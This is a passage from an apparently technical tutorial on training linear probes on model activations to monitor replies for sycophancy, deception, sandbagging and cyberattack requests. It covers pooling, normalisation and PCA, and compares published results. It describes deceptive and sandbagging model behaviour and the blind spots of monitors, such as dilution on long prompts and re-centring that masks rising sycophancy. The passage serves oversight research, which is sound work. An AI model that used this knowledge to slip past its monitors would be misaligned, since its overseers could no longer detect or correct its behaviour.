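| Logistic regression, last token | 0.818 | 0.554 | 0.686 | 0.847 |
| Logistic regression, mean | 0.974 | 0.706 | 0.774 | 0.825 |
| Logistic regression, attention | 0.989 | 0.657 | 0.755 | 0.861 |

For the high-stakes label, the three probes that use every token did best. McKenzie and colleagues found the same on Llama-3.3-70B, where attention, softmax and mean pooling beat the other methods by similar margins and last-token pooling was consistently poor. They explain that the stakes often depend on the whole conversation. Their maximum and rolling-mean probes came close to the best probes only on one medical dataset, perhaps because particular words indicated the stakes there. They also found that mean pooling worked best with small training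 sets, which makes sense because attention has twice as many weights to fit.

For sycophancy the order reversed, with last-token pooling best and the two mean-pooled probes last. Bajwa and Poesio attribute this to the data, where replies follow a template such as "I believe the city of Bishkek is in", and usually only the final word separates a sycophantic reply from an honest one. Mean pooling dilutes that word with the identical words before it, while the last token comes directly after it. Attention can learn which tokens to weight, and in one example it put 38% of its weight on the answer word. The reversal is therefore probably due more to the one-line templates than to sycophancy. The company's model may spread its flattery over several paragraphs, in which case there would be no obvious single token to read.

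A second pattern also reversed for sycophancy. Bajwa and Poesio used some of the directions for steering, which means adding them to the activations while the model runs, and measured how far this moved the model's own yes-or-no judgement of a transcript. For deception and high stakes, logistic regression with mean pooling was the best detector overall, and the difference of means had the strongest steering effect. For sycophancy, the difference of means at the last token detected best, and the attention direction steered best. The template may explain this too, because they never steered with a last-token direction. Apart from the attention direction, they steered with only two directions, both from mean-pooled replies.

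They list further limits:

- They did not test whether the sycophancy probes can tell sycophantic agreement from honest agreement, so the AUROC may partly measure the detection of any reply that echoes the user.
- They chose all layers with a difference-of-means probe, which slightly favours that method.
- A single language model rated the steered replies, and they did not compare its ratings with those of people.

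The AI Liar column also rests on only 54 examples. For its weakest probe, the 95% confidence interval runs from 0.70 to 0.93.

Bajwa and Poesio's scores are well below those from larger models. Their attention probe reached 0.755 on the real conversations, against roughly 0.96 for McKenzie and colleagues' probe on the 70-billion-parameter model. Bajwa and Poesio think model size is the most plausible reason, but size alone seems unlikely to explain so large a gap. McKenzie and colleagues' probe on an 8-billion-parameter Llama still averaged 0.887 over six test sets, against 0.916 for the 70-billion-parameter model. Bajwa and Poesio also used fewer training examples and a different layer and token mask.

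At a false positive rate of 1%, none of the five probes would be of much use on the new data. The attention probe caught 94% of high-stakes messages that resembled its training data, but only 7% of the high-stakes real conversations. For sycophancy, the last-token difference-of-means probe caught 20% and the other four caught about 5% or less, although the attention probe's AUROC was only 0.018 lower than the difference-of-means probe's.

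### How much the rule matters on short texts

*The Hidden States Cookbook* notes that systematic comparisons of pooling rules are still rare and mostly confined to one field. The widest comparison is probably *PoolBench* (Agarwal, 2026), which tested 19 rules on 17 properties of text, such as academic tone and hedging, in three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. Agarwal chose each model's layer using plain mean pooling on training data, so that the choice would not favour whichever rule scored best.

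The best rule, which works with windows of tokens, had an average AUROC of 0.780, compared with 0.764 for the last token. The gap was small on average but varied between properties. Every rule did well on the easiest properties and scored close to chance on some of the hardest, but on six of medium difficulty the best rule was ahead by 0.042 to 0.113. The method for computing the direction mattered more, changing the average by about 0.15.

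The ranking of pooling rules also changes with the task. *Measuring Concept Content in Text from LLM Activations* (2026) looked for environmental, social and governance topics in text. The last token worked best for environmental topics, while the largest value in each dimension worked best for social and governance topics. A developer should therefore compare a few pooling rules by cross-validation, as with layers.

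Almost all of Agarwal's passages have 300 to 500 tokens, a range chosen to keep the effect of length constant, so the comparison cannot show how the rules behave on texts a thousand times longer.

### Very long prompts on Gemini

Kramár and colleagues tested this on Gemini 2.5 Flash, with probes that detect requests for help with cyberattacks. They trained the probes on short prompts, because the activations of long ones did not fit in their hardware's memory, and also chose the thresholds on short prompts. The long harmless prompts in the test averaged more than 900,000 tokens. The table shows the errors of six probes, including false alarms on harmless conversations about computer security.

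| Probe | Long attacks missed | Long harmless prompts flagged | Harmless security conversations flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, mean | 99.13% | 0.5% | 8.20% |
| Linear, exponential moving average | 1.73% | 13.55% | 75.41% |
| Attention | 87.88% | 0.0% | 3.28% |
| Attention within 10-token windows, then the maximum | 3.03% | 1.23% | 11.48% |
| Sum of several maximums ("MultiMax") | 0.4% | 7.76% | 3.28% |
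| Attention, also trained on long prompts | 1.34% | 1.17% | 4.92% |

The two linear probes give the clearest comparison because they were trained the same way, with mean pooling, and differ in how they combine the token scores afterwards. The probe that averaged scores over the whole prompt missed nearly every attack. The one that used a moving average caught nearly all of them, but it also flagged more than one in eight long harmless prompts and three quarters of the harmless security conversations. A likely reason for these false positives is that training with a mean only keeps the average score of a harmless text low, so single tokens can still score high.

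Attention failed on long prompts for much the same reason as the mean. Its weights have to sum to 1 over all tokens, so the decisive token's share shrinks as the prompt gets longer. If that token has 1,000 times the weight of an ordinary one, it receives 91% of the total weight among 100 tokens but only 0.1% among 900,000. Computing attention within 10-token windows prevents this, because the decisive token then shares the weight with at most nine others. Kramár and colleagues selected this design for their further experiments. Its overall error, weighted towards false alarms on ordinary traffic, was 2.64%, compared with 6.18% for the linear probe with mean pooling.

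A MultiMax probe's results depend heavily on how it is trained. The probe has several learned vectors, takes the highest-scoring token for each and adds up those scores. Kramár and colleagues trained one probe with ordinary attention and switched to these maximums only after training. It missed no long attacks but flagged 44% of the long harmless prompts. A version with 20 vectors, trained with the maximums from the start, flagged 82% of those prompts.

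Training on longer examples also solved the problem, as the last row of the table shows, but it was 22 times as expensive. The window design did almost as well without any long examples.

Two details weaken the comparison with linear probes. All but the first two probes in the table pass each activation through a small neural network, so they differ from the linear probes in more than pooling. Kramár and colleagues also report that their training set-up suited larger probes. On public datasets, their linear probe had a median AUROC of 0.814, while logistic regression in earlier work had reached 0.944. A better-trained linear probe might have made fewer errors on short prompts, but averaging would still have caused dilution.

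The company in the running example monitors replies of a few hundred tokens. It scores each reply separately, so the length of the conversation does not dilute a reply's score or raise its chance of a false alarm. Layer 16 with mean pooling performs best in cross-validation. The pooling turns each of the 1,000 training replies into one vector of 4,096 numbers.

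## Normalising the activations

The company could pass its 1,000 averaged vectors directly to logistic regression, but many developers shift and rescale such vectors first. They do this because raw activations rarely average zero, the values in a few dimensions can be thousands of times larger than the rest, and the vectors' overall length varies.

### Outlier dimensions and uneven lengths

Researchers often compare two activations by cosine similarity, which is their dot product divided by the product of their lengths. Timkey and van Schijndel showed in 2021 that a few "rogue" dimensions dominate this measure (cited in Delisle and Tan, 2026, *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*). Suppose the activations of two unrelated texts both have a value of 1,000 in one dimension and random values of +1 or −1 in the other 4,095. Their cosine similarity is about 0.996 because of the one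 large value they share.

Sun and colleagues (2024) defined "massive activations" as values whose magnitude is above 100 and more than 1,000 times the median magnitude in the same token's activation. Chen, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Maximum Activations in Open Large Language Models*, applied this definition to 24 newer models and found such values in 20 of them. The largest magnitude in each model ranged from just over 100 in some Qwen3.5 models to 696,320 in Gemma3-27B-it. In 22 of the 24 models, it occurred in the residual stream, where probes usually read. Models of similar size can differ widely. The maximum was 35,328 in Qwen3-32B but 1,512 in Qwen3-30B-A3B, which uses only some of its weights for each token.

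Massive activations often occur at the first token of a text, so a token mask can sometimes exclude them. Delisle and Tan found that a single direction accounted for between 70% and 99.9% of the variance in the middle layers of ten models. Leaving out the first token reduced this share from 97% to 3% in Llama-3.1-8B, but it remained at 99.7% in Qwen-2.5-7B.

According to *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (2026), the activation of such an outlier token has nearly the same direction and magnitude whatever the input. It therefore carries little information about the text's content, but with mean pooling it can reveal the text's length. If the outlier token's activation is m, it adds m/n to the average of n tokens, which is ten times as much in a 100-token text as in a 1,000-token one. A probe could use this difference as a shortcut if sycophantic texts tended to be shorter.

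*A Geometric Account of Activation Steering through Angle-Norm Decomposition* (Aparin and Gaintseva, 2026) reports how much activation lengths vary three quarters of the way through the layers of several models. The table gives the standard deviation of the length as a percentage of its mean.

| Model | Tokens of the reply | Whole prompt | Last token of the prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B-it | 21.1% | 99.6% | 52.7% |
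| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 12.5% | 140% | 8% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 11% | 478.8% | 7.2% |

In the Llama and Qwen models, the first token's activation vector differs most in length from the rest. The company's probe uses only generated tokens, whose activation vectors are much more even in length. The vectors also get longer with depth, so raw scores from different layers are not on the same scale.

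### Five ways to normalise

In the table, μ and σ contain the mean and standard deviation of each dimension over the training activations, ‖x‖ is the length of x, and C is the covariance matrix, which measures how each pair of dimensions varies together.

| Method | Formula | Preserves | Removes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Centring | x − μ | Distances between activations | The average activation |
| Standardisation | (x − μ) / σ, separately in each dimension | Correlations between dimensions | The average, and differences in spread between dimensions |
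| Unit-length scaling | x / ‖x‖ | Direction from the origin | Length |
| Root-mean-square scaling | x / √(mean of the squared values in x) | Direction from the origin | Length |
| Whitening | C^(−1/2) (x − μ) | Whether a flat surface can separate two classes | The average, all differences in spread, and all correlations |

Centring, standardisation and whitening lose no information if every direction has some variance, because μ, σ and C are enough to reverse them. They do change the relative scale of the directions, which affects penalties and distance measures.

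Unit-length scaling and root-mean-square scaling differ only by a constant factor. With 4,096 dimensions, root-mean-square scaling gives every activation a length of 64 instead of 1. Both methods need no training statistics, and both discard the activation's length. Llama models also apply root-mean-square scaling to each layer's input from the residual stream, so their layers work mainly with directions too. Both methods handle outliers poorly. If one dimension has a value of 10,000 and the others are around 1, unit-length scaling shrinks the others to around 0.0001.

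Whitening changes the activations more than the other normalisations do and needs the most data. For 4,096 dimensions, the covariance matrix C has about 8.4 million distinct entries. The company's 1,000 replies can vary in at most 999 directions, so C shows no variance in the remaining 3,097 and the formula would divide by zero. The usual remedy is to add a small constant to the diagonal of C. *Mitigating Reasoning-Induced Misalignment via Safety-Direction Penalty* (2026) estimates its covariance from 600 activations and adds 0.001. With this constant, whitening multiplies a new activation's component in any direction without measured variance by about 32, including any noise. In *Geometric Stability* (2026), whitening lowered a measure of representation stability from 0.98 to 0.50, which the paper attributes to amplified noise.

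### When the scale changes the probe

Suppose two dimensions separate sycophantic from honest replies equally well, but the values in the second are 100 times larger. A weight of 0.02 on the second dimension then has the same effect on the score as a weight of 2 on the first. An L2 penalty is proportional to the squared weight, so it is 10,000 times smaller for the second dimension (0.0004 versus 4). The fitted probe will therefore rely almost entirely on the second dimension, even though using both would average out some noise. *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* (2026) standardises its 2,560 dimensions before a penalised logistic regression because their variances are uneven.

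Standardisation removes this advantage by treating every dimension as equally likely to be useful. It can also do harm, because it multiplies a dimension with a standard deviation of 0.01 by 100 even if that dimension contains only noise.

Without a penalty, rescaling gives the probe no new options. Let z = (x − μ)/σ be the standardised activation. A probe on raw activations with weights w and bias b gives exactly the same scores as a probe on z with these values:

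weight for dimension j = σ(j)·w(j)

bias = b + Σ w(j)·μ(j)

The same sets of predictions are therefore possible on both scales, with the same training errors. If only one set achieves the lowest error, fitting on either scale must find it. But many surfaces separate the two classes perfectly in the company's data, so the one that the fitting routine finds can depend on the scale.

The scale also affects a difference-of-means probe, even though it has no penalty. On raw activations, the probe's weight for each dimension is the gap between the two class means. Standardising divides that gap by σ, and converting the probe back to raw activations divides it by σ again. If a dimension has 100 times the spread of the others, its weight relative to theirs falls by a factor of 10,000. Bajwa and Poesio standardised the activations for logistic regression but used raw ones for the difference of means,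 so their comparison of the two methods also reflects a difference in scaling. They point out that the raw projections are not centred on zero, so the two kinds of probe cannot share a threshold. This offset does not affect the AUROC.

The bias can compensate for a non-zero mean in the activations if it is present and properly fitted. *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (2026) describes poorly fitted biases in probes on Pythia-410M that predict numbers instead of labels. In three tasks, the average target was too large for the bias to reach during training. Probes on raw activations still made useful predictions because the activations' non-zero mean acted as a substitute bias. Centring only the activations removed this substitute, and the probes then did worse in every case than always guessing the average. When the targets were centred, the probes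 worked with or without centred activations.

### Folding the scaler into the probe

A probe trained on standardised activations does not have to standardise anything in use. Its score is

Σ w(j)·(x(j) − μ(j))/σ(j) + b = Σ (w(j)/σ(j))·x(j) + (b − Σ w(j)·μ(j)/σ(j))

The right-hand side is an ordinary linear probe on the raw activation, with weights w/σ and a new bias. Take a probe with two dimensions:

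- The fitted weights are 0.5 and 1.2, and the bias is −0.4.
- The training means are 2 and 300, and the standard deviations are 0.5 and 100.
- The folded weights are 0.5/0.5 = 1 and 1.2/100 = 0.012.
- The folded bias is −0.4 − (0.5·2/0.5 + 1.2·300/100) = −6.

An activation of (3, 400) standardises to (2, 1), which scores 1 + 1.2 − 0.4 = 1.8. The folded probe computes the same score directly from the raw activation, as 3 + 4.8 − 6 = 1.8, so the company's probe needs no extra operations for standardisation.

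Folding also prevents the common mistake of saving the weights without the scaler. *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* stores the scaler with each probe instead of folding it in, and reapplies it to each new dataset.

Whitening also folds into the weights, because it is linear once μ and C are fixed, but unit-length scaling does not, because it divides each activation by its own length. If the scaling comes before pooling in training, it must also come before pooling in use, and likewise if it comes after. The order matters because the average of several unit vectors generally differs from the average activation scaled to unit length.

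### Where the means and deviations come from

The means and standard deviations are part of the fitted probe, so they must come from the training data alone. In five-fold cross-validation, this means recomputing them for every fold from the four parts used for fitting. Ben-Ami, Cohen and Baskin (2026), in *Have I Seen Enough?*, follow this rule for probes on video-language models.

If the means and standard deviations are calculated partly from test replies, information about the test set leaks into the probe. The effect is small when both sets come from the same source, because adding 200 replies to 1,000 barely changes the average. It can be large when the test set comes from a different source, because standardising that set with its own statistics removes any offset between the sources, and that offset would be present in real use. Yoo and Skapars (2026), in *Probe Generalization as Subspace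 Selection for OOD Deception Detection*, avoided this by applying the means and standard deviations of their training set unchanged to three new deception datasets.

The calculation must also not depend on the label. If the company standardised its sycophantic and honest replies separately, both classes would have a mean of zero in every dimension, which would remove the difference that the probe should learn. Standardising by some other group can be useful. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* standardises the activations of each audited model separately, so that a probe cannot identify a model by the typical size of its activations. This preserved the difference between honest and manipulated examples because every model supplied both. It also leaked nothing from the test set because each model belonged entirely to one split.

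### Re-centring on unlabelled data

A new system prompt or a model update may shift all activations by the same amount. The developer can keep the original scaler, as *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) does when it applies a base model's probe to distilled versions of that model. The developer can instead re-centre the probe by replacing the training mean with the mean of unlabelled activations from the new setting.

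Re-centring adds the same number to every score. It leaves the ranking within the new setting unchanged, and with it the AUROC, but it changes which replies exceed a fixed threshold. If the shift had nothing to do with the behaviour, this repairs the threshold. But the average activation also depends on how common the behaviour is. Say that sycophantic replies score +2 on average and honest ones −2:

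| Setting | Sycophantic replies | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Training set | 50% | 0 |
| Real use | 2% | −1.92 |
| Real use after a harmful update | 20% | −1.2 |

If the company re-centres its probe on real traffic, every score rises by 1.92. Honest replies then average −0.08, so roughly half of them exceed a threshold of 0. For a rare behaviour, matching the average of the new traffic to that of the honest training replies would be better, and changes the scores by only 0.08 in this example. But repeating this adjustment after the harmful update would lower every score by 0.8 and hide part of the rise in sycophancy.

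In *Can You Trust Frozen Hematology Foundation Models under Acquisition Shift?*, Sharma and Tapadiva (2026) measured this effect on images. They trained linear probes on 15 image models to recognise five types of white blood cell, then tested them on images from other sources. Standardising the new images with their own means and standard deviations helped when the cell types were equally common. When one type dominated, as in real blood samples, standardising lowered the F1 score (a measure of accuracy between 0 and 1) by 0.07.

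To correct this, they sorted the new images with the old probe, computed a mean for each predicted type and weighted these means equally. This raised the average F1 score in all 18 combinations of image source and class shares, by 0.059 overall. The method would be less reliable for a rare behaviour. With a true positive rate of 80% and a false positive rate of 5%, the sycophancy probe would flag 65 of 1,000 real replies, but 49 of those would be honest, so the mean for "sycophantic" replies would mostly reflect honest ones.

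A shift in the average of unlabelled activations can come from a harmless offset, a change in the base rate, or both, and the average alone can't show which. In *Cross-lingual Calibration of Pre-Generation Success Probes for Multilingual LLM Routing*, Paganelli, Civelli and colleagues (2026) trained probes on English prompts to predict whether a model would solve a maths problem. In nine other languages, the probes still ranked problems usefully, but their probabilities became less accurate. The activations differ between languages, and so may the share of problems that the model solves. Separating the two causes requires some labelled examples from the new setting, which can also be used to recalibrate the probabilities.

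### Probes with and without normalisation

Few studies compare the same probe on raw and normalised activations. Aparin and Gaintseva made the broadest comparison, training linear probes for truthfulness, sentiment and toxicity on seven models and four datasets. Scaling the activations to unit length changed accuracy by at most 0.9 percentage points. Probes given only the length were between 45% and 58% accurate, which is close to guessing. The result held even for Gemma-2-9B-it, whose activations vary most in length, although all the probes on that model were fairly weak.

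Bakker and Louizos (2026) provide less direct evidence in *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models*. They replaced each activation with its angles to 600 reference examples, so its length could not affect the probe. Probes trained on these angles predicted whether a reply was unsafe with an AUROC of 0.949 on one dataset and 0.875 on another, compared with 0.965 and 0.886 for ordinary probes. The angles also combined all layers, so the slightly lower AUROC may not be due to removing length.

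Scaling made more difference in *Harmfulness Propagation Dynamics* (2026), which projects activations onto a direction at each layer and classifies the resulting sequence of scores. Scaling both the activations and the directions to unit length raised the F1 score by 1.8 to 2.3 percentage points on three models. This method compares scores across layers, and raw lengths differ most between layers, so scaling would probably help a single-layer probe less.

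None of these experiments used standardisation, the most common choice for penalised logistic regression. A developer can compare raw and standardised activations by cross-validation, but should try several penalty strengths on each, because the same penalty can be weak on raw activations and strong on standardised ones. The company standardises its 1,000 vectors using their means and standard deviations, and saves these values so that it can incorporate them into the finished probe.

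## Reducing the dimensions with PCA

The company now has 1,000 standardised vectors of 4,096 numbers each. Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the directions along which these vectors vary most, so the company can keep those directions and drop the rest. PCA does not use the labels, so if a behaviour causes little variation, the information needed to detect it can be lost with the dropped directions.

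### From the covariance matrix to the components

PCA takes five steps:

1. Subtract the training mean μ from every activation, and stack the n centred activations as the rows of a matrix X.
2. Compute the covariance matrix C = XᵀX / (n − 1).
3. Find the eigenvectors of C. These are the unit vectors v that C stretches without turning, so that Cv = λv for some number λ, the eigenvalue.
4. Keep the k eigenvectors with the largest eigenvalues, as the columns of a matrix V.
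5. Replace each activation x with its k coordinates, z = Vᵀ(x − μ).

The variance of the activations along a unit vector v is vᵀCv. To maximise it while keeping the length of v at 1, we set the derivative of vᵀCv − λ(vᵀv − 1) with respect to v to zero, which gives Cv = λv. So v must be an eigenvector of C, and the variance along it is its eigenvalue λ. The first principal component is therefore the eigenvector with the largest eigenvalue. Each later component has the largest variance among the directions perpendicular to all earlier ones.

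Take two dimensions that each have a variance of 5, with a covariance of 4 between them:

- The first component is (1, 1)/√2, with a variance of 9. The second is (1, −1)/√2, with a variance of 1.
- The first component accounts for 9/10 of the total, so its explained variance is 90%.
- A centred activation of (3, 1) has the coordinates 4/√2 ≈ 2.83 and 2/√2 ≈ 1.41.
- Dropping the second coordinate turns this activation into (2, 2).

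Software usually computes the singular value decomposition X = USVᵀ instead of forming the large covariance matrix. The columns of this V are all the components, and component j has variance s(j)²/(n − 1), where s(j) is the jth diagonal entry of S.

The company's 1,000 centred vectors add up to zero, so any one of them can be calculated from the other 999, and at most 999 components can have any variance. Keeping all 999 would only rotate the data. Rotation doesn't change the scores from logistic regression with an L2 penalty, so PCA affects such a probe only by dropping components.

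Most developers who apply PCA then use the labels to fit a classifier to the k coordinates. If the classifier has weights θ and bias b, its direction in the original space is w = Vθ and its bias there is b − w·μ. Ferrando de las Morenas, Suau and colleagues (2026) combine the weights this way in *Dynamically Scaled Activation Steering*, so their probes don't need a separate projection step at inference. A few researchers instead use a single component as the probe's direction, without fitting a classifier.

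### When PCA discards the behaviour

Suppose activations vary along only two perpendicular directions. The position along the first depends on the topic, has a variance of 100 and is unrelated to the label. The position along the second depends on the behaviour. Honest replies average −1 and sycophantic ones +1, with a variance of 0.25 within each class. In a balanced training set, the total variance along the behaviour direction is 1 + 0.25 = 1.25.

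The first component captures the topic and accounts for 98.8% of the variance. A probe that keeps only this component can do no better than guess. If the values in each class are normally distributed, the discarded component would have given about 97.7% accuracy, because each class mean lies two standard deviations from the midpoint between the means.

Standardising before PCA may or may not help. If topic and behaviour each occupy one dimension of the activation, standardising gives both dimensions a variance of 1. The topic no longer comes first because of its larger variance, but every direction now has the same variance, so chance differences in the sample determine which one comes first.

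Real activations usually mix topic and behaviour within a dimension. If one dimension is (topic + behaviour)/√2 and the other is (topic − behaviour)/√2, both have a variance of about 50.6, so standardising divides them by the same number and the topic still accounts for 98.8% of the variance. With thousands of dimensions, standardising gives more variance to signals that move many dimensions together. If the topic moves 100 dimensions together and the behaviour moves 4 others, their components have variances of about 100 and 4.

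Class balance also matters, because the behaviour falls further down the list of components when sycophantic replies are rare. PCA needs no labels, so the company could fit it to a large random sample of real replies. But only 2% of those are sycophantic, so the gap between the class means would add only 0.02 × 0.98 × 2² ≈ 0.08 to the variance, compared with 1 in the balanced set.

Some behaviours can be detected from the first components alone. In *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models*, Kazei (2026) asked Qwen3-1.7B 784 factual questions and trained probes on its activations at the last prompt token. A probe using only the first two components distinguished upcoming refusals from confident wrong answers with 86.9% accuracy, compared with 73.2% for always predicting a wrong answer. The two outcomes overlapped heavily in the middle layers, but the refusals formed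 a separate cluster by the last layer. All 147 refusals were to questions about events after the model's training data ended, so some of this separation may reflect the dates in the questions.

### Cutting components or shrinking weights

An L2 penalty also limits how much a probe relies on low-variance directions, but it does so gradually. The comparison is exact for ridge regression, which predicts a number by least squares with an L2 penalty. Relative to a fit without a penalty, ridge regression multiplies the contribution of component j by

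s(j)² / (s(j)² + α)

where α is the strength of the penalty. PCA multiplies it by 1 if the component is among the first k and by 0 otherwise. The table applies both to 1,000 examples from the topic case, with a third component of minor noise added.

| Component | Variance | PCA, k = 1 | Ridge, α = 10 | Ridge, α = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Topic | 100 | 1 | 1.00 | 0.99 |
| Behaviour | 1.25 | 0 | 0.99 | 0.56 |
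| Minor noise | 0.01 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.01 |

Even the strong penalty preserves more than half of the behaviour's contribution. The topic does not predict the label, so its weight is close to zero whatever the penalty. The score therefore still ranks replies mainly by the behaviour.

These factors apply to logistic regression only by analogy. Each example's influence depends on its predicted probability, which changes with the weights, so no component has a fixed factor. The penalty still generally affects low-variance directions most.

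Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, tested probes with PCA and probes with an L2 penalty on 113 yes-or-no tasks, such as recognising spam or ungrammatical sentences, using activations from Google's Gemma-2-9B. The PCA probe reduced the activations to at most 100 components, then applied logistic regression without a penalty. The other applied logistic regression with an L2 penalty to all dimensions. The researchers used validation data to choose the number of components and the penalty strength from ten values each. Of the five kinds of classifier they compared, logistic regression with the L2 penalty most often had the highest test AUROC.

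A developer can also combine the two. Kazei keeps 16 components and applies a moderate L2 penalty to their weights.

### Choosing the number of components

Cross-validation can choose k along with the penalty. For each k, the company tries several penalty strengths, and it includes a probe without PCA in the comparison. In each fold, it has to recompute the components, like the means and standard deviations, from the 800 replies used for fitting, which allow at most 799 components. It needs only one decomposition per fold, because the first 50 components are the same whether it keeps 50 or 500.

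Very small datasets need to be split differently. Kantamneni and colleagues left out two examples at a time when they had 4 to 12 examples, used six-fold cross-validation when they had 13 to 128, and held out a fifth of the data once when they had more.

A common shortcut is to keep enough components to explain a set share of the variance, such as 95%. In the topic case, this rule keeps one component and loses the information about the behaviour. It could also keep only one component on raw activations with massive values, since Delisle and Tan found models in which a single direction accounts for more than 99% of the variance.

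*Rhetorical Questions in LLM Representations* (2026) uses explained variance more carefully. It compares difference-of-means probes on the first 64 components with the same probes on full activations and finds negligible differences in AUROC. The 64th component explains very little variance, so the paper argues that later components are unlikely to add useful signal. It also uses 64 components for logistic regression.

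A component with little variance can still separate the classes well. A difference-of-means probe on unscaled activations hardly uses such a component, because the gap between the class means can only be small there, but logistic regression can give it a large weight. For example, a component with a variance of 0.01 might have class means of −0.09 and +0.09 and a standard deviation of 0.044 within each class. It would separate about 98% of the examples correctly.

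In Kazei's refusal probe, for example, the line between the two class means lies almost entirely in the plane of the first two components, but the direction that logistic regression finds does not, and the two directions are 63° apart.

Quaremba, Yan and colleagues (2026) measured the effect of k in *Linear Probing Provides Robust and Efficient Detection of Machine-Generated Text*. They trained probes on Llama-3-8B to tell machine-written from human-written text, with 1,500 training examples per dataset. Each detector averages the scores of its probes, one per layer. The table shows each detector's AUROC on the four parts of their hardest benchmark.

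| Components | First paragraphs | Continuations | Summaries | Style transfer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.907 | 0.825 | 0.932 | 0.776 |
| 50 | 0.962 | 0.927 | 0.970 | 0.874 |
| 100 | 0.971 | 0.942 | 0.978 | 0.896 |
| 250 | 0.974 | 0.948 | 0.976 | 0.906 |
| No PCA | 0.987 | 0.952 | 0.985 | 0.910 |

On these four datasets, the full activations did better than PCA every time, so the dropped components contained a little useful information. On the other twelve datasets, the gap was at most 0.006 in either direction, which fits Quaremba and colleagues' description of performance with and without PCA as nearly identical. Ten components were too few even though this task should suit PCA well, because the two kinds of text already separate along the first two components from layer 6 onwards. Varying the strength of the L2 penalty over a thousandfold range, by contrast, changed the AUROC by at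 most 0.002.

The number of PCA components may affect accuracy without affecting calibration. Zhang, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *TabPFN beyond Tabular Data*, trained classifiers on the outputs of image, text and audio networks. In their tests with ten classes, logistic regression was 80.0% accurate with 8 or 16 components, 86.1% with 32 or 48, and 87.2% with 64 or 96. The expected calibration error stayed between 0.063 and 0.065. They did not test chat models or behavioural labels, so the best number of components may differ for a behavioural probe.

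### What the reduction saves

PCA speeds up training. Ferrando de las Morenas and colleagues trained toxicity probes on 32 toxic and 32 harmless sentences. Training on five components was 40 times faster than training on the full activations for Qwen 2.5 (1.5B), and 57 times faster for Gemma 2 (2B). Training took milliseconds per layer, so the speedup matters mainly to someone fitting thousands of probes.

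They had also expected PCA to reduce overfitting, because there were far fewer sentences (64) than dimensions. In cross-validation, one component was too few and five or more gave similar results, but the probes without PCA did not overfit significantly either.

The reduction also saves storage while a developer experiments. With 100 components, each activation takes up about 2.4% of the original space. Quaremba and colleagues used the reduced activations to train a single probe on all layers, with 100 numbers from each. For a model with 32 layers, the probe has 3,200 inputs instead of 131,072. On their hardest benchmark, it did about as well as averaging the separate layers' scores, or slightly worse.

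PCA doesn't change the amount of compute needed to run a finished single-layer probe. Once the PCA projection is folded into the probe's weights, the company's probe has 4,096 weights, however many components it used in training.

### Finding a direction without a classifier

In *Representation Engineering*, Zou, Phan and colleagues (2023) used PCA to find a direction without fitting a classifier. To study honesty, for example, they gave a model the same text twice, once with an instruction to be honest and once with an instruction to be dishonest, and subtracted one activation from the other. They used the first principal component of many such differences as their "reading vector" and scored a new activation by its dot product with that vector. They report that 5 to 128 examples were typically enough.

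They also reversed the sign of every other difference before running PCA. Without this step, PCA can miss the behaviour. Suppose each difference is the same vector δ plus some noise. Centring subtracts the average difference, which is δ, and leaves only the noise. With alternating signs, the differences average about zero and vary along δ with a variance of roughly the squared length of δ. The first component is then close to δ if nothing else in the pairs varies more. Pairs that also differ in length or topic may yield a direction for length or topic instead.

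Whoever writes the two instructions knows which text is which, so the method has label information available, even though Zou and colleagues describe it as unsupervised. A developer with these labels could instead average the differences, which gives a difference-of-means probe. Without labels, PCA finds an axis but doesn't show which end corresponds to honesty. Choosing the wrong end turns an AUROC of 0.9 into 0.1, so the developer needs at least a few labelled examples to set the sign.

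*AxBench* (2025) compares directions found with and without labels. For each of 500 concepts, it uses 144 training texts and tests each method on two layers of two Gemma models:

| Method | Mean AUROC |
|---|---|
| Difference of means | 0.942 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 |
| First component of differences between random pairs | 0.712 |
| First component of the positive examples | 0.652 |

The random pairs put the method of Zou and colleagues at a disadvantage, because two texts in a pair can belong to the same class or differ in many other ways. Contrast pairs would remove much of that variation. Still, the gap shows that we can't safely assume the largest variation is the concept of interest.

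Labels can also help choose among components. *Steering the Language Axis* (2026) looks for a direction that separates two languages. It computes 150 components and selects the one with the largest Cohen's d, which is the difference between the class means divided by the classes' shared standard deviation. In the topic case, the topic has a d of 0 and the behaviour has a d of 4, so this rule would select the behaviour component. The rule keeps only one component, so it works less well if the difference between the classes is spread over several.

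### Which components work on new kinds of deception

Yoo and Skapars studied whether the choice of components affects how well a deception probe works on new data. They trained probes on layer 15 of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, using replies in which the model played a role and had an opportunity to lie. After they removed ambiguous replies, 172 deceptive and 59 honest ones remained. They standardised the averaged activations, kept the first 100 components and used logistic regression with an L2 penalty.

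The three test sets involve other situations:

- In Insider Trading Report, the model acts as a trader and decides whether to admit that it used inside information.
- In Insider Trading Confirm, it has already hidden this and has to say whether it used any.
- In Sandbagging, it has instructions to do badly on some tasks on purpose.

A probe trained on the full role-playing activations had an AUROC of 0.706 on the first test set, 0.874 on the second and 0.606 on the third. Yoo and Skapars then trained a probe on each test set's own data, using the same 100 components and five-fold cross-validation, and these probes reached 0.936, 0.950 and 0.869. The 100 components therefore contained enough information to detect the deception, but the direction learned from role-playing did not generalise well to the test sets.

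They next searched for components that would also work on the new data. They started with none, repeatedly added whichever component most improved the AUROC on the new data, and stopped when no addition gained more than 0.001. They always fitted the weights on role-playing data, but used labels from the new data to choose the components. The search selected an average of 15, 8 and 14 components for the three sets. The AUROC on held-out examples was 0.929 for Insider Trading Report and 0.832 for Sandbagging, close to the scores of probes trained on those sets.

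This search shows that suitable components exist, but it is not a practical way to find them, because a developer with enough labelled examples of the new situation could train on those examples directly and do slightly better.

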